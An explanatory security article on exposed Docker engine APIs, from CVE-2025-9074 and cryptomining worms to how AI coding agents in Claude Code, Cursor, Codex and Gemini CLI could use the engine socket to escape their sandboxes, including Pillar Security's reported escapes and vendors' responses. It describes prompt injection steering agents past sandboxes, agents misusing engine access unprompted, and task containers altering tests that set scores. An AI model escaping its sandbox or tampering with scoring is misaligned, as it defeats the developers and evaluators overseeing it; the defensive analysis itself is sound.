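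The API was reachable without the user mounting the engine socket or choosing any unusual setting. Docker Desktop has an option for opening the API on a local port without TLS, but the internal port was open even with this option switched off. Enhanced Container Isolation, Docker Desktop's stricter isolation mode, did not prevent access either.

The record credits Felix Boulet and Philippe Dugre with finding the flaw. It affected versions from 4.25 until Docker fixed it in 4.44.3 on 20 August 2025. Version 4.28, one of those affected, came out in February 2024, so vulnerable versions had been available for at least 17 months before the fix.

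Docker rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard measure of severity. NIST's *CVE-2025-9074 Detail*, the US government's entry, shows Docker's score but no separate assessment by NIST. Docker assessed the attack as simple, requiring no special privileges and able to seriously affect systems besides Docker Desktop. It classified the attack as local because the request has to come from inside the user's machine.

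An attacker could meet that condition by persuading a developer to run a malicious image. SecurityWeek's *Docker Desktop Vulnerability Leads to Host Compromise* describes another possibility, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a program into sending web requests to an address the attacker chooses. A vulnerable web application in an otherwise harmless container could pass requests to the engine this way, so the attacker would not need to run any code in the container. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Critical vulnerability in Docker Desktop*, Boulet's demonstration needed only two requests to start a container with access to a Windows computer's C: drive.

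### Why the effect differed between Windows and macOS

The flaw gave attackers access to the same engine API on both systems. What they could do to the physical computer depended on which of its files Docker Desktop could reach.

On Windows, Docker Desktop can run its engine through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), Microsoft's software for running Linux inside Windows. In that setup, an attacker could create a container that mounts the computer's main drive. Dugre said the attacker could then replace a Windows system file and gain administrator rights, SecurityWeek reported.

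According to the official record, which is more cautious, the attacker could mount the drive with the privileges of the user running Docker Desktop. If so, the attacker could replace a system file only if that user's privileges allowed it. Even without administrator rights, though, the attacker could access the developer's own files.

On macOS, the operating system also limits what Docker Desktop can access. Dugre explained that Docker Desktop runs without administrator rights and, by default, cannot access most of the file system. Trying to mount one of the user's directories makes macOS ask the user for permission. An unexpected request might alert the user to an attack, but it offers no protection if the user approves it out of habit.

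Mac users were still at risk because an attacker could take full control of all their other containers, including any databases or passwords inside them. Dugre also warned that the attacker could mount Docker Desktop's configuration and change it to install a backdoor.

According to Red Hot Cyber, Dugre said that the flaw did not affect the Linux version of Docker Desktop, but Docker's official record lists Linux among the affected platforms. People who use Docker Desktop on Linux therefore also have reason to update. The record does not list Docker Engine as affected when it runs on a Linux server without Docker Desktop.

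There is little evidence that criminals used the flaw. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that demonstration code existed. In December, a feed called KEVIntel listed the flaw as exploited, with 70% confidence, but CIRCL's copy of the entry gives no details of an attack. According to the entry, CISA had not added the flaw to its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

Docker evidently designed Docker Desktop on the assumption that only the product's own components would contact the engine over its internal network, but users' containers could send traffic there too. Docker's documentation had long warned administrators that containers might be able to reach an engine port even when a firewall blocked other machines from it. Security checks that look only for socket mounts would also miss this flaw, because a container without any mounts could control the engine.

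On 28 September 2026, Docker released Docker Desktop 4.93.0 to fix a similar flaw in another channel between the virtual machine and the physical computer, the service that forwards connections to Unix sockets. The service had accepted forwarding requests from code inside the virtual machine without adequately limiting the file paths they could name. Docker says this could expose any file path on the physical computer to manipulation.

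## What have attackers done with engine APIs left open on the internet?

Since at least 2019, criminals have searched the internet for engine APIs that accept requests from anyone and used them to run their own software on other people's machines. Early attackers mined cryptocurrency, using the machines' processors for calculations that a currency such as Monero rewards with new coins. Later groups also stole data and passwords, and relayed their traffic through the machines to hide where it came from.

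An attacker can use an engine whose network port a person or a tool has opened without authentication, with no need for a software flaw or a stolen password. Cryptocurrency mining doesn't require control of the host, because an ordinary container can use the machine's processor. Many of the incidents were therefore thefts of computing power, although the same access would have allowed a container escape.

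### Graboid

*Graboid*, a 2019 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the first mining worm the team had seen spread through Docker containers. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

The attacker instructed an open engine to download the worm's image from Docker Hub. The image included a Docker client, so each infected machine could send requests to other open engines. A second image contained the mining program, which the attacker had renamed after the web server NGINX.

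About every 100 seconds, each machine infected with the worm chose three addresses at random from a list on the attacker's servers. It installed the worm on the first, stopped the miner on the second and started the miner on the third. A machine therefore mined only after another infected machine had started its miner. Unit 42 could not tell whether this was poor design, a weak attempt to avoid detection or a way to keep the network running. The worm could also download new scripts, so its operator could have switched from mining to something more destructive.

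Unit 42 wrote that Graboid had spread to more than 2,000 engines, but the evidence for this number is weak. The worm's list of targets contained 2,034 addresses, 57.4% of them in China and 13% in the United States. The report does not show that the worm reached them all. The researchers also found more than 2,000 exposed engines using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but this count only measures how many machines the worm could have attacked.

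To estimate how fast Graboid could spread, Unit 42 simulated the worm on 2,000 machines and assumed that 30% would fail. The simulated worm reached the remaining 1,400 in about an hour, and about 900 were mining at any one time. The 1,400 follows from the assumed failure rate, so it doesn't show how many machines the real worm infected.

The evidence that Graboid had some real victims is stronger. Fourteen of the 15 servers that controlled the worm were on its target list, which suggests that the attacker had taken them over through their engines. Docker Hub had also recorded more than 10,000 downloads of the worm's image and 6,500 of the miner's, though these counts may include repeat downloads by the same machine and downloads by researchers. Docker removed the images after Unit 42 reported them.

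### Kinsing

Aqua Security's *Threat Alert* described a more persistent campaign in 2020. For months, attackers had been trying to install a program called Kinsing through open engine APIs, making thousands of attempts on most days.

The attackers had each engine start an ordinary Ubuntu container, which downloaded a script of more than 600 lines. The script switched off security settings, cleared logs and scheduled itself to run again every minute. It also killed competing miners and deleted other criminals' containers and images, so the attackers evidently expected to find rivals on the same machines. It then installed Kinsing, which took instructions from the attackers' servers and ran a miner.

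Kinsing also tried to reach other machines. It searched for SSH keys and for records of the machines a user had logged in to, then tried every combination of user name and key on each machine. An open engine could therefore endanger machines that had no container engine. It is unclear how often this method worked, because a new Ubuntu container normally has no SSH keys and Aqua does not say whether the attackers also mounted the host's files.

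Aqua counted attempts but did not say how many machines were infected or where it had observed the attempts. The company inferred from the volume of attempts that the attackers had considerable resources and were not improvising. That is plausible, but one automated scanner can make thousands of attempts a day.

Other companies' coverage may not add evidence. Trend Micro's *Misconfigured Docker Daemon API Ports Attacked for Kinsing Malware Campaign* (2020), for example, summarises Aqua's findings. Attackers kept using Kinsing for years, and in August 2023 Aqua reported that they were now also installing it through a flaw in the chat server Openfire.

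### TeamPCP and PCPJack

In December 2025, a group called TeamPCP began a campaign to break into cloud systems through open Docker engines and several other routes. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm Beelzebub was the first to describe the campaign, which it called Operation PCPcat. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) analyzes it in detail. Morag, who works for the security company Flare, observed the attacks through honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do to them, and also examined the group's scripts and Telegram channels.

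TeamPCP's scanner took address ranges from published lists of cloud companies' networks. It searched those ranges for open Docker engines and open installations of Ray, software that spreads computing jobs, including AI training, across many machines. When an engine accepted its requests, the scanner used it to start a container that shared the host's network and restarted automatically. Scripts in the container then installed tools for relaying traffic and more scanners, so that each compromised machine helped find others.

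If the container belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, another script collected the cluster's credentials and tried to install the same software in every container it could reach. It also tried to place a privileged container on every node, with the node's entire file system mounted inside. The attackers sought control of the hosts as well as their computing power, and a single infected container could let them take over the whole cluster.

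Morag identified 185 servers that the group had compromised in the Docker part of the campaign. Most were running a container with the same distinctive start-up command. One control server's address appeared on 182 of the machines, and a second address appeared on the other three. This is stronger evidence than Graboid's target list or Aqua's count of attempts, because it comes from traces the attack left on particular machines.

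Morag also repeats other researchers' estimate that at least 60,000 servers were compromised. The analysis cited beside it is about React2Shell, a flaw in web applications that TeamPCP also exploited, so the estimate cannot serve as a count of open Docker engines.

According to Morag, the group aimed to build a network of relays and scanners, steal data, extort its victims and mine cryptocurrency. The mining apparently earned little. About 27 gigabytes of stolen data was published in compressed files on Telegram channels linked to the group. Most of it came from hacked websites and exposed databases, so the total does not show how much was stolen through open engines alone. TeamPCP also claimed to use ransomware, but Morag could not verify this.

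Little of this was technically new. Criminals had exploited open Docker engines for years, and the group TeamTNT had sought publicity online in much the same way between 2019 and 2024. Morag found that TeamPCP had copied much of its code from elsewhere and changed it slightly, probably with the help of AI. TeamPCP stood out for how much of the work it had automated. Its activity peaked around Christmas Day 2025, and the servers behind the campaign then became largely inactive.

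Another worm, PCPJack, appeared in early May 2026. Deepwatch's *PCPJack Cloud Worm Targeting Exposed Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on research by SentinelLabs, lists Docker among the worm's targets, along with Kubernetes, several databases and vulnerable web applications. Deepwatch also associates the worm with a rivalry with TeamPCP. PCPJack steals passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programs use to access online services. Unlike a cryptocurrency miner, a stolen key can remain useful to the attacker after the owner has closed the port and deleted the attacker's container.

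### Why the number of victims is uncertain

Unit 42's Shodan search roughly indicates how many engines were exposed in 2019, but it is a poor guide to 2026 because administrators have since opened and closed many ports and Docker has changed its software.

Internet scans can overcount open engines. An open port 2375 may belong to a different program or to a honeypot that imitates an engine. Unless the scanner checks further, it may also count an engine that rejects clients without a certificate. A machine whose address changes during a survey can appear twice.

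Scans also miss engines that use unusual ports, are switched off at the time or are behind a firewall that admits only certain addresses. *Can't connect to docker starting debug port 2375* (2026), a thread on the forum of Toradex, which makes small industrial computers, describes an engine that a developer had set to accept unencrypted connections. The engine displayed a warning that its API was accessible, but a scan from another machine reported the port as closed, and the developer then noticed new firewall rules. An internet survey would have missed this engine, although programs on the same machine might have been able to reach it.

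Honeypots record attackers' methods in detail, but the attacks they record have no real victims. Honeypots also miss attackers who scan other networks or recognise the decoy.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for traces on infected machines, as Morag did, but this method probably undercounts infections. Graboid stopped some rival miners and Kinsing's script deleted rivals' containers, so one attacker can remove the evidence of another. Owners may delete a strange container without reporting it. A search for known control servers also misses machines that connect to an unknown one.

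Kinsing and TeamPCP both tried to spread to other machines from each engine they compromised, so even an exact count of compromised engines would not show how many machines attackers reached.

### Docker's plan to refuse unauthenticated connections

Attackers would lose the opening that all these campaigns used if Docker Engine refused to open a network port without authentication. Docker has repeatedly announced this change. Karlsson (2024), in *docs*, added a formal notice of it to Docker's documentation in March 2024. A reviewer pointed out that, since version 20.10, the engine had been logging a warning that the next release would remove support for unauthenticated connections.

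Docker included the notice in its release notes for version 26.0. Its list of deprecated features, which it plans to remove, set version 28.0 as the target. Docker says an engine from version 27.0 onwards won't start if it accepts remote connections and its settings explicitly turn off TLS or certificate checks. The planned TLS requirement exempts `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself.

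The engine's source code contradicts this account. Debian's copy of *daemon.go* from version 28.5.2 contains the function that opens the engine's ports. If an administrator configures a network port without certificate checks, the function logs a warning that anyone with access to the network can gain root access, waits one second, and then opens the port.

If the administrator has not chosen a TLS setting and the port accepts connections from other machines, the engine waits another 15 seconds to draw attention to its warnings, then opens the port anyway. Explicitly switching TLS off avoids this delay, because the code treats that setting as a deliberate choice. According to the documentation, the same setting causes the engine to fail, but the code's own warnings describe that failure as a change for future versions.

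Docker's (2024) list of removals for version 27.0 does not mention a refusal either. Docker did complete a related change on schedule. In version 27.0, it disabled by default an option that could let web pages send requests to the engine, and it removed the option in 28.0.

Docker (2026) has since replaced version 28.5.2, releasing version 29.10.0 on 16 November 2026. But Docker's list of deprecated features, which already covers changes in version 29.0, still does not mark unauthenticated connections as removed. In July 2026, the developer on the Toradex forum also saw a warning that a future version would refuse such connections, but did not specify the version in use. An administrator who relies on the documentation may therefore believe that an update has closed a port that remains open.

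A real refusal would affect an engine only after its owner installed the new version and restarted it, and forgotten servers may run old software for years. Warnings and a 15-second delay are also easy to miss on a server that starts unattended.

Some owners open the port because a tool needs it, and they may look for a way around any new restriction. The example in Docker's remote-access instructions opens an unencrypted port on an address that only the same machine can reach. An administrator who changes that address to one that accepts outside connections will expose the engine, unless a firewall or the engine itself prevents it.

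### Developers' own computers

Morag reports that Azure and AWS hosted 97% of the servers TeamPCP compromised, and concludes that the group was targeting cloud systems. The group's scanner searched cloud companies' address ranges, so the percentage partly reflects where the group searched. It can't be used to estimate how many engines were open on other networks.

A laptop at home or in an office usually sits behind a router or firewall that blocks unexpected connections from the internet, so a scanner like TeamPCP's normally cannot reach the laptop's container engine, even if the engine listens on a network port. An attacker would need another way in, such as a malicious web page or container image that sends requests to the engine from inside the computer. Internet scans and public honeypots do not detect such attacks, so the reports on these campaigns cannot show how common the attacks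 are.

Some developers work on machines that these scanners can reach. They may rent a cloud server for a project and open its engine port so they can use the Docker client on their laptop. That server looks the same to a scanner as one that runs a company's website. A server set up for a short test is equally exposed while it is running, and its owner may pay less attention to its logs.

Attackers in these campaigns also searched compromised machines for credentials. Kinsing looked for SSH keys. On servers it entered through React2Shell, TeamPCP collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, Git passwords and `.env` files, which often contain a project's passwords. Developers' own computers often hold the same kinds of files.

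## Why do AI development setups inherit the exposure?

Developers build and test much of today's software in containers, so a coding agent that works on it often needs a container engine. To fix a fault in a web application, for example, an agent may have to rebuild the application's image, start it alongside a database and run the tests. Without an engine, the agent can edit the code but may not be able to check that the change works. Docker's early-2026 guide to running agents in containers, *Advanced configurations*, describes mounting the engine socket as a way to let agents build images, run containers and use Docker Compose.

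Many AI products also use an engine to isolate the agent by running it or its commands in a container. The program that creates this container needs access to the engine's API. The five arrangements below differ in which programs have this access and whether the agent can use it.

### An agent on the developer's own machine

In the simplest setup, the agent runs on the host under the developer's account, and its commands run inside a process sandbox. If that account can open the host's engine socket, the sandbox has to block the agent's commands from reaching it.

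Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work this way. Its sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, it covers the shell commands that the model runs and any processes they start. These can write only to the project directory and a few other places, and can reach only approved network addresses.

Other parts of Claude Code run outside the sandbox. Anthropic lists local tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) among the processes that keep the developer's full access. These processes can open the engine socket if the developer can.

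On Linux, blocking Unix sockets requires an optional filter that the developer may have to install separately. Without it, the sandbox's file restrictions may not stop a command from reaching the container engine, because a program can connect to a socket even through a read-only mount.

On macOS, a sandbox setting can also expose a container engine that listens on a local network port. Developers can change the setting to let sandboxed commands reach a test server on the same computer, but this opens every local port. Anthropic warns that a local service without authentication could then act outside the sandbox on the command's behalf. An engine API without authentication would be such a service.

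### An agent in a dev container

A dev container runs the whole agent, including its file tools and tool servers, inside a container. An editor such as VS Code uses the host's container engine to create the container and mount the project in it. The editor can send requests to that engine, but the agent cannot unless someone gives it the engine's socket or another connection.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a preconfigured dev container with a firewall as one option for letting Claude work unattended. But if the project itself needs Docker, the developer has to choose between sharing the host's engine and running a second one, just as a build server's administrator does.

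Docker advises developers to mount the socket only if they fully trust the code the agent is working with. Few projects that download packages from strangers meet that condition, and the advice doesn't cover the web pages and other text the agent may read.

A dev container's settings can also be stored in the project, in a directory named `.devcontainer`. An agent that can write to this directory can change which mounts the editor requests at the next rebuild. A developer who rebuilds without reading the changes could accidentally give the agent access to the socket.

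### A controller that starts worker containers

Some agent platforms divide the work between a controller, which communicates with the user and the model, and worker containers, which run the agent's commands. Only the controller needs access to the container engine.

OpenClaw is a platform for running AI agents. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, it runs an agent's tools directly on the host unless the user turns on sandboxing, which uses Docker by default. OpenClaw's *Docker backend* lists the standard restrictions on a worker: no network, no Linux capabilities and a read-only root file system. OpenClaw also blocks mounting the engine socket or common credential directories in a worker. It resolves symbolic links before checking a path, so a link cannot be used to get around this rule.

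The Gateway can also run in a container. It then uses the host's engine socket, and the workers run beside it on the host. Its container therefore does little to protect the host if an attacker takes over the Gateway. OpenClaw tells users not to pass the socket on to the workers, but users can exempt certain commands from sandboxing, and by default these run through the Gateway. If the Gateway's container has access to the socket, an exempted command may be able to use it.

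OpenHands, another agent platform, has used a similar design. To start its local application with Docker, OpenHands instructs users to mount the host's Docker socket in the application's container. Mac users are also told to check that Docker Desktop's default socket is enabled. Ted Neward's notes mark this local application as deprecated. OpenHands' *Use Docker with Agent Canvas* describes a newer package that runs the agent server and its tools in one container, where they can access only the directories and other resources that the user exposes.

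A controller with engine access can become a confused deputy, like the web server that creates containers for its visitors in Docker's example. A prompt injection may influence the model's output, so the controller must not let that output determine a worker's mounts or privileges.

### Tool servers in containers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI applications to find and use outside tools. Programs called MCP servers provide these tools, such as web search or database queries. When the model calls a tool, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. Many MCP servers come from third parties, so developers have a reason to run them in containers.

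Docker makes an MCP Gateway for this purpose. According to Docker, the gateway finds the server that offers the requested tool and starts it in a container if it is not already running. The gateway limits the container's privileges, network access and resource use, and supplies any passwords or keys the server needs. The agent can request tools from the gateway, and only the gateway sends requests to the engine.

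The gateway can also run in a container. A Collabnix tutorial mounts the host's engine socket in that container so that the gateway can start the tool servers. An attacker who took over the gateway could control the host through that socket, however tightly the gateway restricted each server.

A tool server may also offer container management as a tool. The agent can then use the engine without connecting to the socket itself, because the server sends the requests. A local tool server of this kind runs outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox.

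### A test harness that starts a container for each task

A test harness is software that gives an AI model a set of tasks and scores the results. For coding tasks, it can start a new container for each task, let the model work there, and then run tests on the code. The harness needs access to a container engine to start these containers, but a task container needs that access only if the task itself involves containers.

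If a task container can reach the harness's engine, it can read and change the containers of other tasks on the same machine. Those containers may hold the tests that determine a score. The results would then be unreliable even if the host held nothing worth stealing.

Researchers have begun to test the harnesses themselves. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on how safely agents run code. One of them, SandboxEval, looked for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while an open-source framework for AI safety tests ran untrusted code written by a model.

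### Claude Code's advice on Docker

A developer can follow Claude Code's sandbox instructions and still give the agent access to the container engine. The documentation warns against letting sandboxed commands reach the engine socket, but it also explains how to run Docker commands outside the sandbox.

One setting lets sandboxed commands use particular Unix sockets. Anthropic warns that allowing the Docker socket, for example, "effectively grants access to the host system". According to Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, the setting works only on macOS. On Linux, the alternative opens every Unix socket. A Linux developer who uses it just so the agent can reach a key-management program and sign its code changes may therefore also expose the container engine.

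The `docker` command does not work inside the sandbox, so in May 2026 Anthropic's *Sandboxing* suggested that developers exclude all `docker` commands from it. *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, also from Anthropic, still gave this advice in June. By October, Anthropic was telling developers to exclude only the Docker commands they need, such as Docker Compose commands. It now warns that an excluded command runs with the developer's full access, and that excluding all `docker` commands exempts everything `docker` can do.

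The narrower exclusion still leaves a way to the host. Docker Compose reads a file in the project that specifies which containers to create and what to mount in them. Anthropic points out that Claude can write this file and then run Docker Compose on it outside the sandbox.

Excluded commands still go through Claude Code's permission system. Depending on the settings, the developer approves the command, a second AI model reviews it, or it runs without a prompt. Approval is a weak check if the developer sees only a familiar Compose command, because the dangerous setting may be in the Compose file.

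Claude Code excludes commands from its sandbox by matching their text. Tests that use a library such as Testcontainers connect to the engine directly, so excluding `docker` commands does not make them work. A developer could exclude the test command instead, but all the test code, including code the agent has just written, would then run with the developer's full access.

Claude can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. An administrator can turn this off, but commands on the exclusion list still run outside it. Unless the organisation requires the sandbox, a project's settings files can add to that list, so a developer who downloads a project may also get its exclusions.

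Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes another coding agent whose sample settings also run `docker` outside the sandbox. Anthropic does list stronger options for Claude Code, including Docker Sandboxes, a product that gives the agent a microVM with a private engine.

### The inheritance argument

The exposure in these arrangements follows from three premises:

1. A process sandbox or container limits the processes inside it and their child processes.
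2. The engine runs outside that boundary. The containers it creates get their restrictions from the request, not from the program that sent it.
3. The agent can get the engine to accept a request whose settings the agent chooses, either directly or through another program.

If all three are true, the agent can use the engine to run code outside its boundary, with as much access to the host as the engine can give. The boundary is therefore only as strong as the control over access to the engine. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, makes the same point when it calls a privileged background program a second execution environment.

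The first two premises describe how sandboxes and Docker normally work, so they hold whatever model the agent uses. The third depends on the setup. It is false for a worker container if the controller fixes all the settings and has no flaw the worker can exploit. It is true for an agent that can edit a Compose file and run Docker Compose outside the sandbox without an effective check.

An engine running as root on a Linux host gives the agent control of the whole machine, while a private engine exposes only the isolated environment it serves.

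The sandbox still stops a mistaken command from deleting files outside the project, as long as the command does not go through the engine. It will not stop an agent that uses the engine in this way, but this argument is not evidence of how often agents will do so.

Little research on agent security addresses this kind of gap. According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the survey is designed on the assumption that whoever writes its rules is honest, and none deals with mistakes in writing them. An engine socket in the wrong container is often such a mistake. The sandbox may enforce its rules perfectly and still fail to protect the host, because someone added an exception without realising how much it allowed.

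### What agents add to an older risk

Build servers gave untrusted code access to the engine long before coding agents existed, and in 2017 Cherny and Dulce described developers' computers as attractive targets. Agents make the problem worse mainly by giving attackers more ways to get a harmful command run.

Agents and build servers both run code by design. A build server's jobs usually follow a script that the team can read beforehand, but an agent often writes its code moments before running it. In a guide to deploying agents, Anthropic contrasts them with traditional software that follows predetermined paths. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so an administrator cannot review all its commands in advance.

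The larger change is that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike compilers and ordinary build scripts. Anthropic gives the example of a README file with unusual instructions that Claude Code might incorporate into its actions. University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* gives a fetched web page and a file in a copied project as examples of content an agent reads while it works. Cohen and colleagues add bug reports, logs and documentation. Attackers who cannot get code into a project may still be able to post a bug report that an agent will read.

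Agents also take many steps without asking anyone. Claude Code originally asked for approval before most commands, but people who approve one request after another may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

When an agent asks for approval less often, safety depends more on the sandbox. In one of its modes, Claude Code approves sandboxed commands automatically because the sandbox is supposed to contain them. If those commands can reach the engine socket, the sandbox no longer contains them, and the developer has already given up the check that might have caught a harmful request. The same applies to an unattended agent in a dev container with the socket mounted. Models may also misuse this access without an attacker's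 involvement.

An AI agent on a developer's machine runs all day alongside the passwords and keys already stored there. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including credential files, and Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to block. Anthropic's deployment guide lists many files that can hold credentials, such as `.env` files, cloud access keys and Docker's saved registry logins.

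A developer can block these files and restrict the agent's network access. Anthropic considers both limits necessary, because an agent that can read a key but cannot send it anywhere does less harm. The agent can bypass both by asking the engine to start a new container, where neither limit applies.

### Does a build script already have the same access?

This exposure is arguably not specific to AI. If a developer's account can open the engine socket, so can any build script or package installer the developer runs. An attacker who controls such a script can do everything a misled agent can.

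This is correct about the damage an attacker can do. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 lists malicious packages and compromised build scripts alongside prompt injection as dangers that the sandbox limits. Anthropic's deployment guide also says that the principles for running any partly trusted code apply to agents.

The objection is weaker when applied to an attack's chance of success. An attacker has to change a build script, or something it runs, to abuse it, but may only need to place text where an agent will read it to abuse the agent. A team can also review a script, fix its package versions and expect it to behave much the same way each time, whereas the commands an agent runs in response to injected text can vary. If a command fails, a script usually stops, but an agent can read the error message and try another way. The models' resistance to prompt injection reduces this difference,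 but Anthropic still recommends limits outside the model in case that resistance fails.

Agents also run build scripts, so their risks add to those the scripts already posed. The software blog Arrange Act Assert cites untrusted installation scripts as a reason to keep the host's engine socket away from the processes an agent starts. These scripts are also a risk when no agent runs them. If a team blocks its agent from the socket but runs the project's installation scripts under an account that can open it, a malicious package can still take over the host.

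## Which AI tools have been found exposed, and how did their makers respond?

In 2026, security researchers showed that agents in several AI tools could use a container engine to reach the host from inside their sandbox or container. The makers disagreed about whether this was a fault. Of three that received nearly the same report, Cursor fixed the problem, OpenAI paid for the report but did not class the problem as a vulnerability, and Google's Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk.

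### The flaw in Cursor's sandbox

Cursor is an AI code editor. In its Auto-Run Sandbox mode, the agent runs commands without asking the developer to approve each one, and a process sandbox is supposed to keep its changes inside the project and a few temporary directories. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), versions before 3.0.0 on macOS let the agent use Docker Desktop to read and change files in the user's home directory. The agent could also run commands on the Mac with the user's privileges, and Cursor did not show another permission prompt.

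Anyone who can write to the home directory can also run commands, because it holds files that other programs run later, such as the script that runs when a new terminal window opens.

Docker Desktop's virtual machine did not prevent this, because the product's file sharing gave access to the home directory.

The official record and the researcher's account list different conditions for the attack. The record lists Docker Desktop and the Dev Containers CLI, a command-line tool for creating dev containers, as required software. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, written for Pillar Security (Lisichkin, 2026), does not mention the Dev Containers CLI but says that the user also had to turn on Cursor's network access. Sandboxed mode was on by default. Administrators should therefore update all older copies of Cursor on Macs with Docker Desktop, even those that do not meet every condition in either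 list.

GitHub, which supplied the record, rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 (high). NIST has not published its own score. According to GitHub's rating, the attack is simple and needs no existing access to the computer, but it works only under particular conditions and with some user involvement. Opening a project that contains a prompt injection could be enough involvement.

Docker's higher score for its own 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-9074, included serious effects on other systems, while GitHub's rating of the Cursor flaw included none. But a stolen SSH or cloud key can give access to other systems, so the Cursor flaw could harm a company well beyond one laptop.

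Cursor released version 3.0, which fixed the flaw, on 2 April 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). Pillar published its findings on 20 July, and the official record followed on 11 August. A company that uses such records to prioritise updates would have learned of the flaw four months after the fix.

Users had other reasons to update sooner, because version 3.0 also fixed two flaws, found by Cato AI Labs, that each let an ordinary-looking prompt break out of the sandbox. Pillar's summary lists two more escapes fixed in the same version, neither of which used Docker.

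### Three responses to the same report

Pillar reported the finding to Cursor, to OpenAI for its coding agent Codex, and to Google for its coding agent Gemini CLI. On macOS, all three tools relied on sandbox profiles that block everything not expressly allowed. Google's Antigravity, another coding tool that Pillar examined, had a less strict sandbox that allowed everything except specific forbidden operations.

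The stricter design did not help because a profile does not control what Docker Desktop does at the agent's request. This gap underlies the inheritance argument.

macOS classes a connection to a Unix socket as a network operation, Lisichkin explains. A sandbox with no network access therefore blocked the engine socket too. When a developer turned on network access, perhaps so that the agent could download packages, the same change could open the socket.

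| Tool | Network access in the sandbox | Maker's response to Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The user had to turn it on | Accepted the report, rated it high and fixed the flaw |
| Codex | Off by default | Agreed that the behaviour was unintended, paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE |
| Gemini CLI | On in the default macOS profile | Said that its documentation described the risk and that this was not a bug |

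Pillar's summary obscures these differences. Cohen and colleagues list the Docker finding for all three tools in a single table row, mark it as fixed, and link to only one advisory, Cursor's.

The detailed post reports a fix for the Docker problem only in Cursor, but some press coverage suggested broader fixes. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reported that the problem had affected all three products and had been resolved. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* said that three vendors had patched, but did not separate the Docker finding from Pillar's six other findings. Codex or Gemini CLI users who read only the summaries could wrongly conclude that an update had fixed the problem.

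Google lowered the severity of two findings in the same series because it considered them difficult to exploit. Both concerned Antigravity, so they don't show how the Gemini CLI team assessed the Docker route.

### OpenAI's explicit setting

OpenAI's reviewers accepted that an agent could be led to write outside its workspace, and that they had not intended this. But they considered the problem dependent on the user's configuration and environment, since it did not affect every session. They said that in Codex's current permission system, a network proxy blocks access to a Unix socket unless the active profile allows it. A developer would therefore have to explicitly allow the connection to Docker.

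In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* stated that Codex runs with network access off by default and asks for approval before running a command that needs it. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes the newer permission profiles, calls socket access an escape hatch for tools such as Docker and advises using it sparingly. A developer has to name the Docker socket to add it to a profile, so it is hard to add by accident.

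But the protection depends on the proxy, which is off by default according to the June documentation. If a developer turned on network access without the proxy, Codex's commands had unrestricted outbound access. The rule that refuses unlisted sockets was part of the proxy's settings, so it would not have applied.

In Pillar's test of Codex, Lisichkin selected the sandbox with an older setting and turned on network access, without listing any socket. According to OpenAI, selecting a sandbox that way makes Codex use its older settings instead of the permission profiles. So OpenAI's answer seems to describe a protection that was not active in the test.

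The newer profiles still leave some doubt. Turning on network access in a profile does not by itself start the proxy, so a team still has to confirm that the proxy is running before relying on the socket rule. OpenAI also describes the profiles as a beta feature under active development.

### What Google's documentation covered

The Gemini CLI team's position was that its documentation already spelled out the risks. Lisichkin does not say which page the team meant.

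Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, as it stood in August 2026, warns that a sandbox reduces risks without eliminating them, and advises users to choose the most restrictive profile that allows their work. It adds that the default macOS profile limits writing to the project directory but allows network access and broad reading of files. A reader who knows how macOS treats sockets could infer that the agent can reach Docker.

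Few developers are likely to make that connection themselves. The page describes the sandbox as a security barrier between the AI's operations and the user's environment, but does not mention that a sandboxed command could use Docker to write elsewhere. A warning that some risk remains is not enough for developers to know that they should block the engine socket.

According to the same page, users who run Gemini CLI in a container and also want its container-based sandbox must share the host's Docker socket, so that the tool can start sandbox containers beside its own. Google does not warn there that sharing the socket also gives the outer container a way around its own isolation.

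Gemini CLI also came closer to being exposed by default than the other two tools. Users had to turn on its sandbox, but on macOS the standard profile then allowed network access without further changes. OpenAI's argument about an explicit setting would therefore not excuse Gemini CLI's exposure.

### Is an exposure that needs a non-default setting a vulnerability?

OpenAI's position has a reasonable basis. Nearly every sandbox has settings that weaken it, because some tasks need more access than others. If each such setting counted as a vulnerability, security databases would contain many entries that no update could fix. A developer may also knowingly accept the risk of sharing the host's engine with an agent. Containerd's maintainers reason similarly when they close reports of attacks that require access to containerd's socket.

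This reasoning assumes that the person who changes a setting knows what it allows. That holds fairly well when a developer adds the Docker socket to a list of permitted sockets, although they may still underestimate what the engine can do. But developers turn on general network access to download packages or read documentation, and nothing about that choice suggests that the agent will be able to change files in their home directory.

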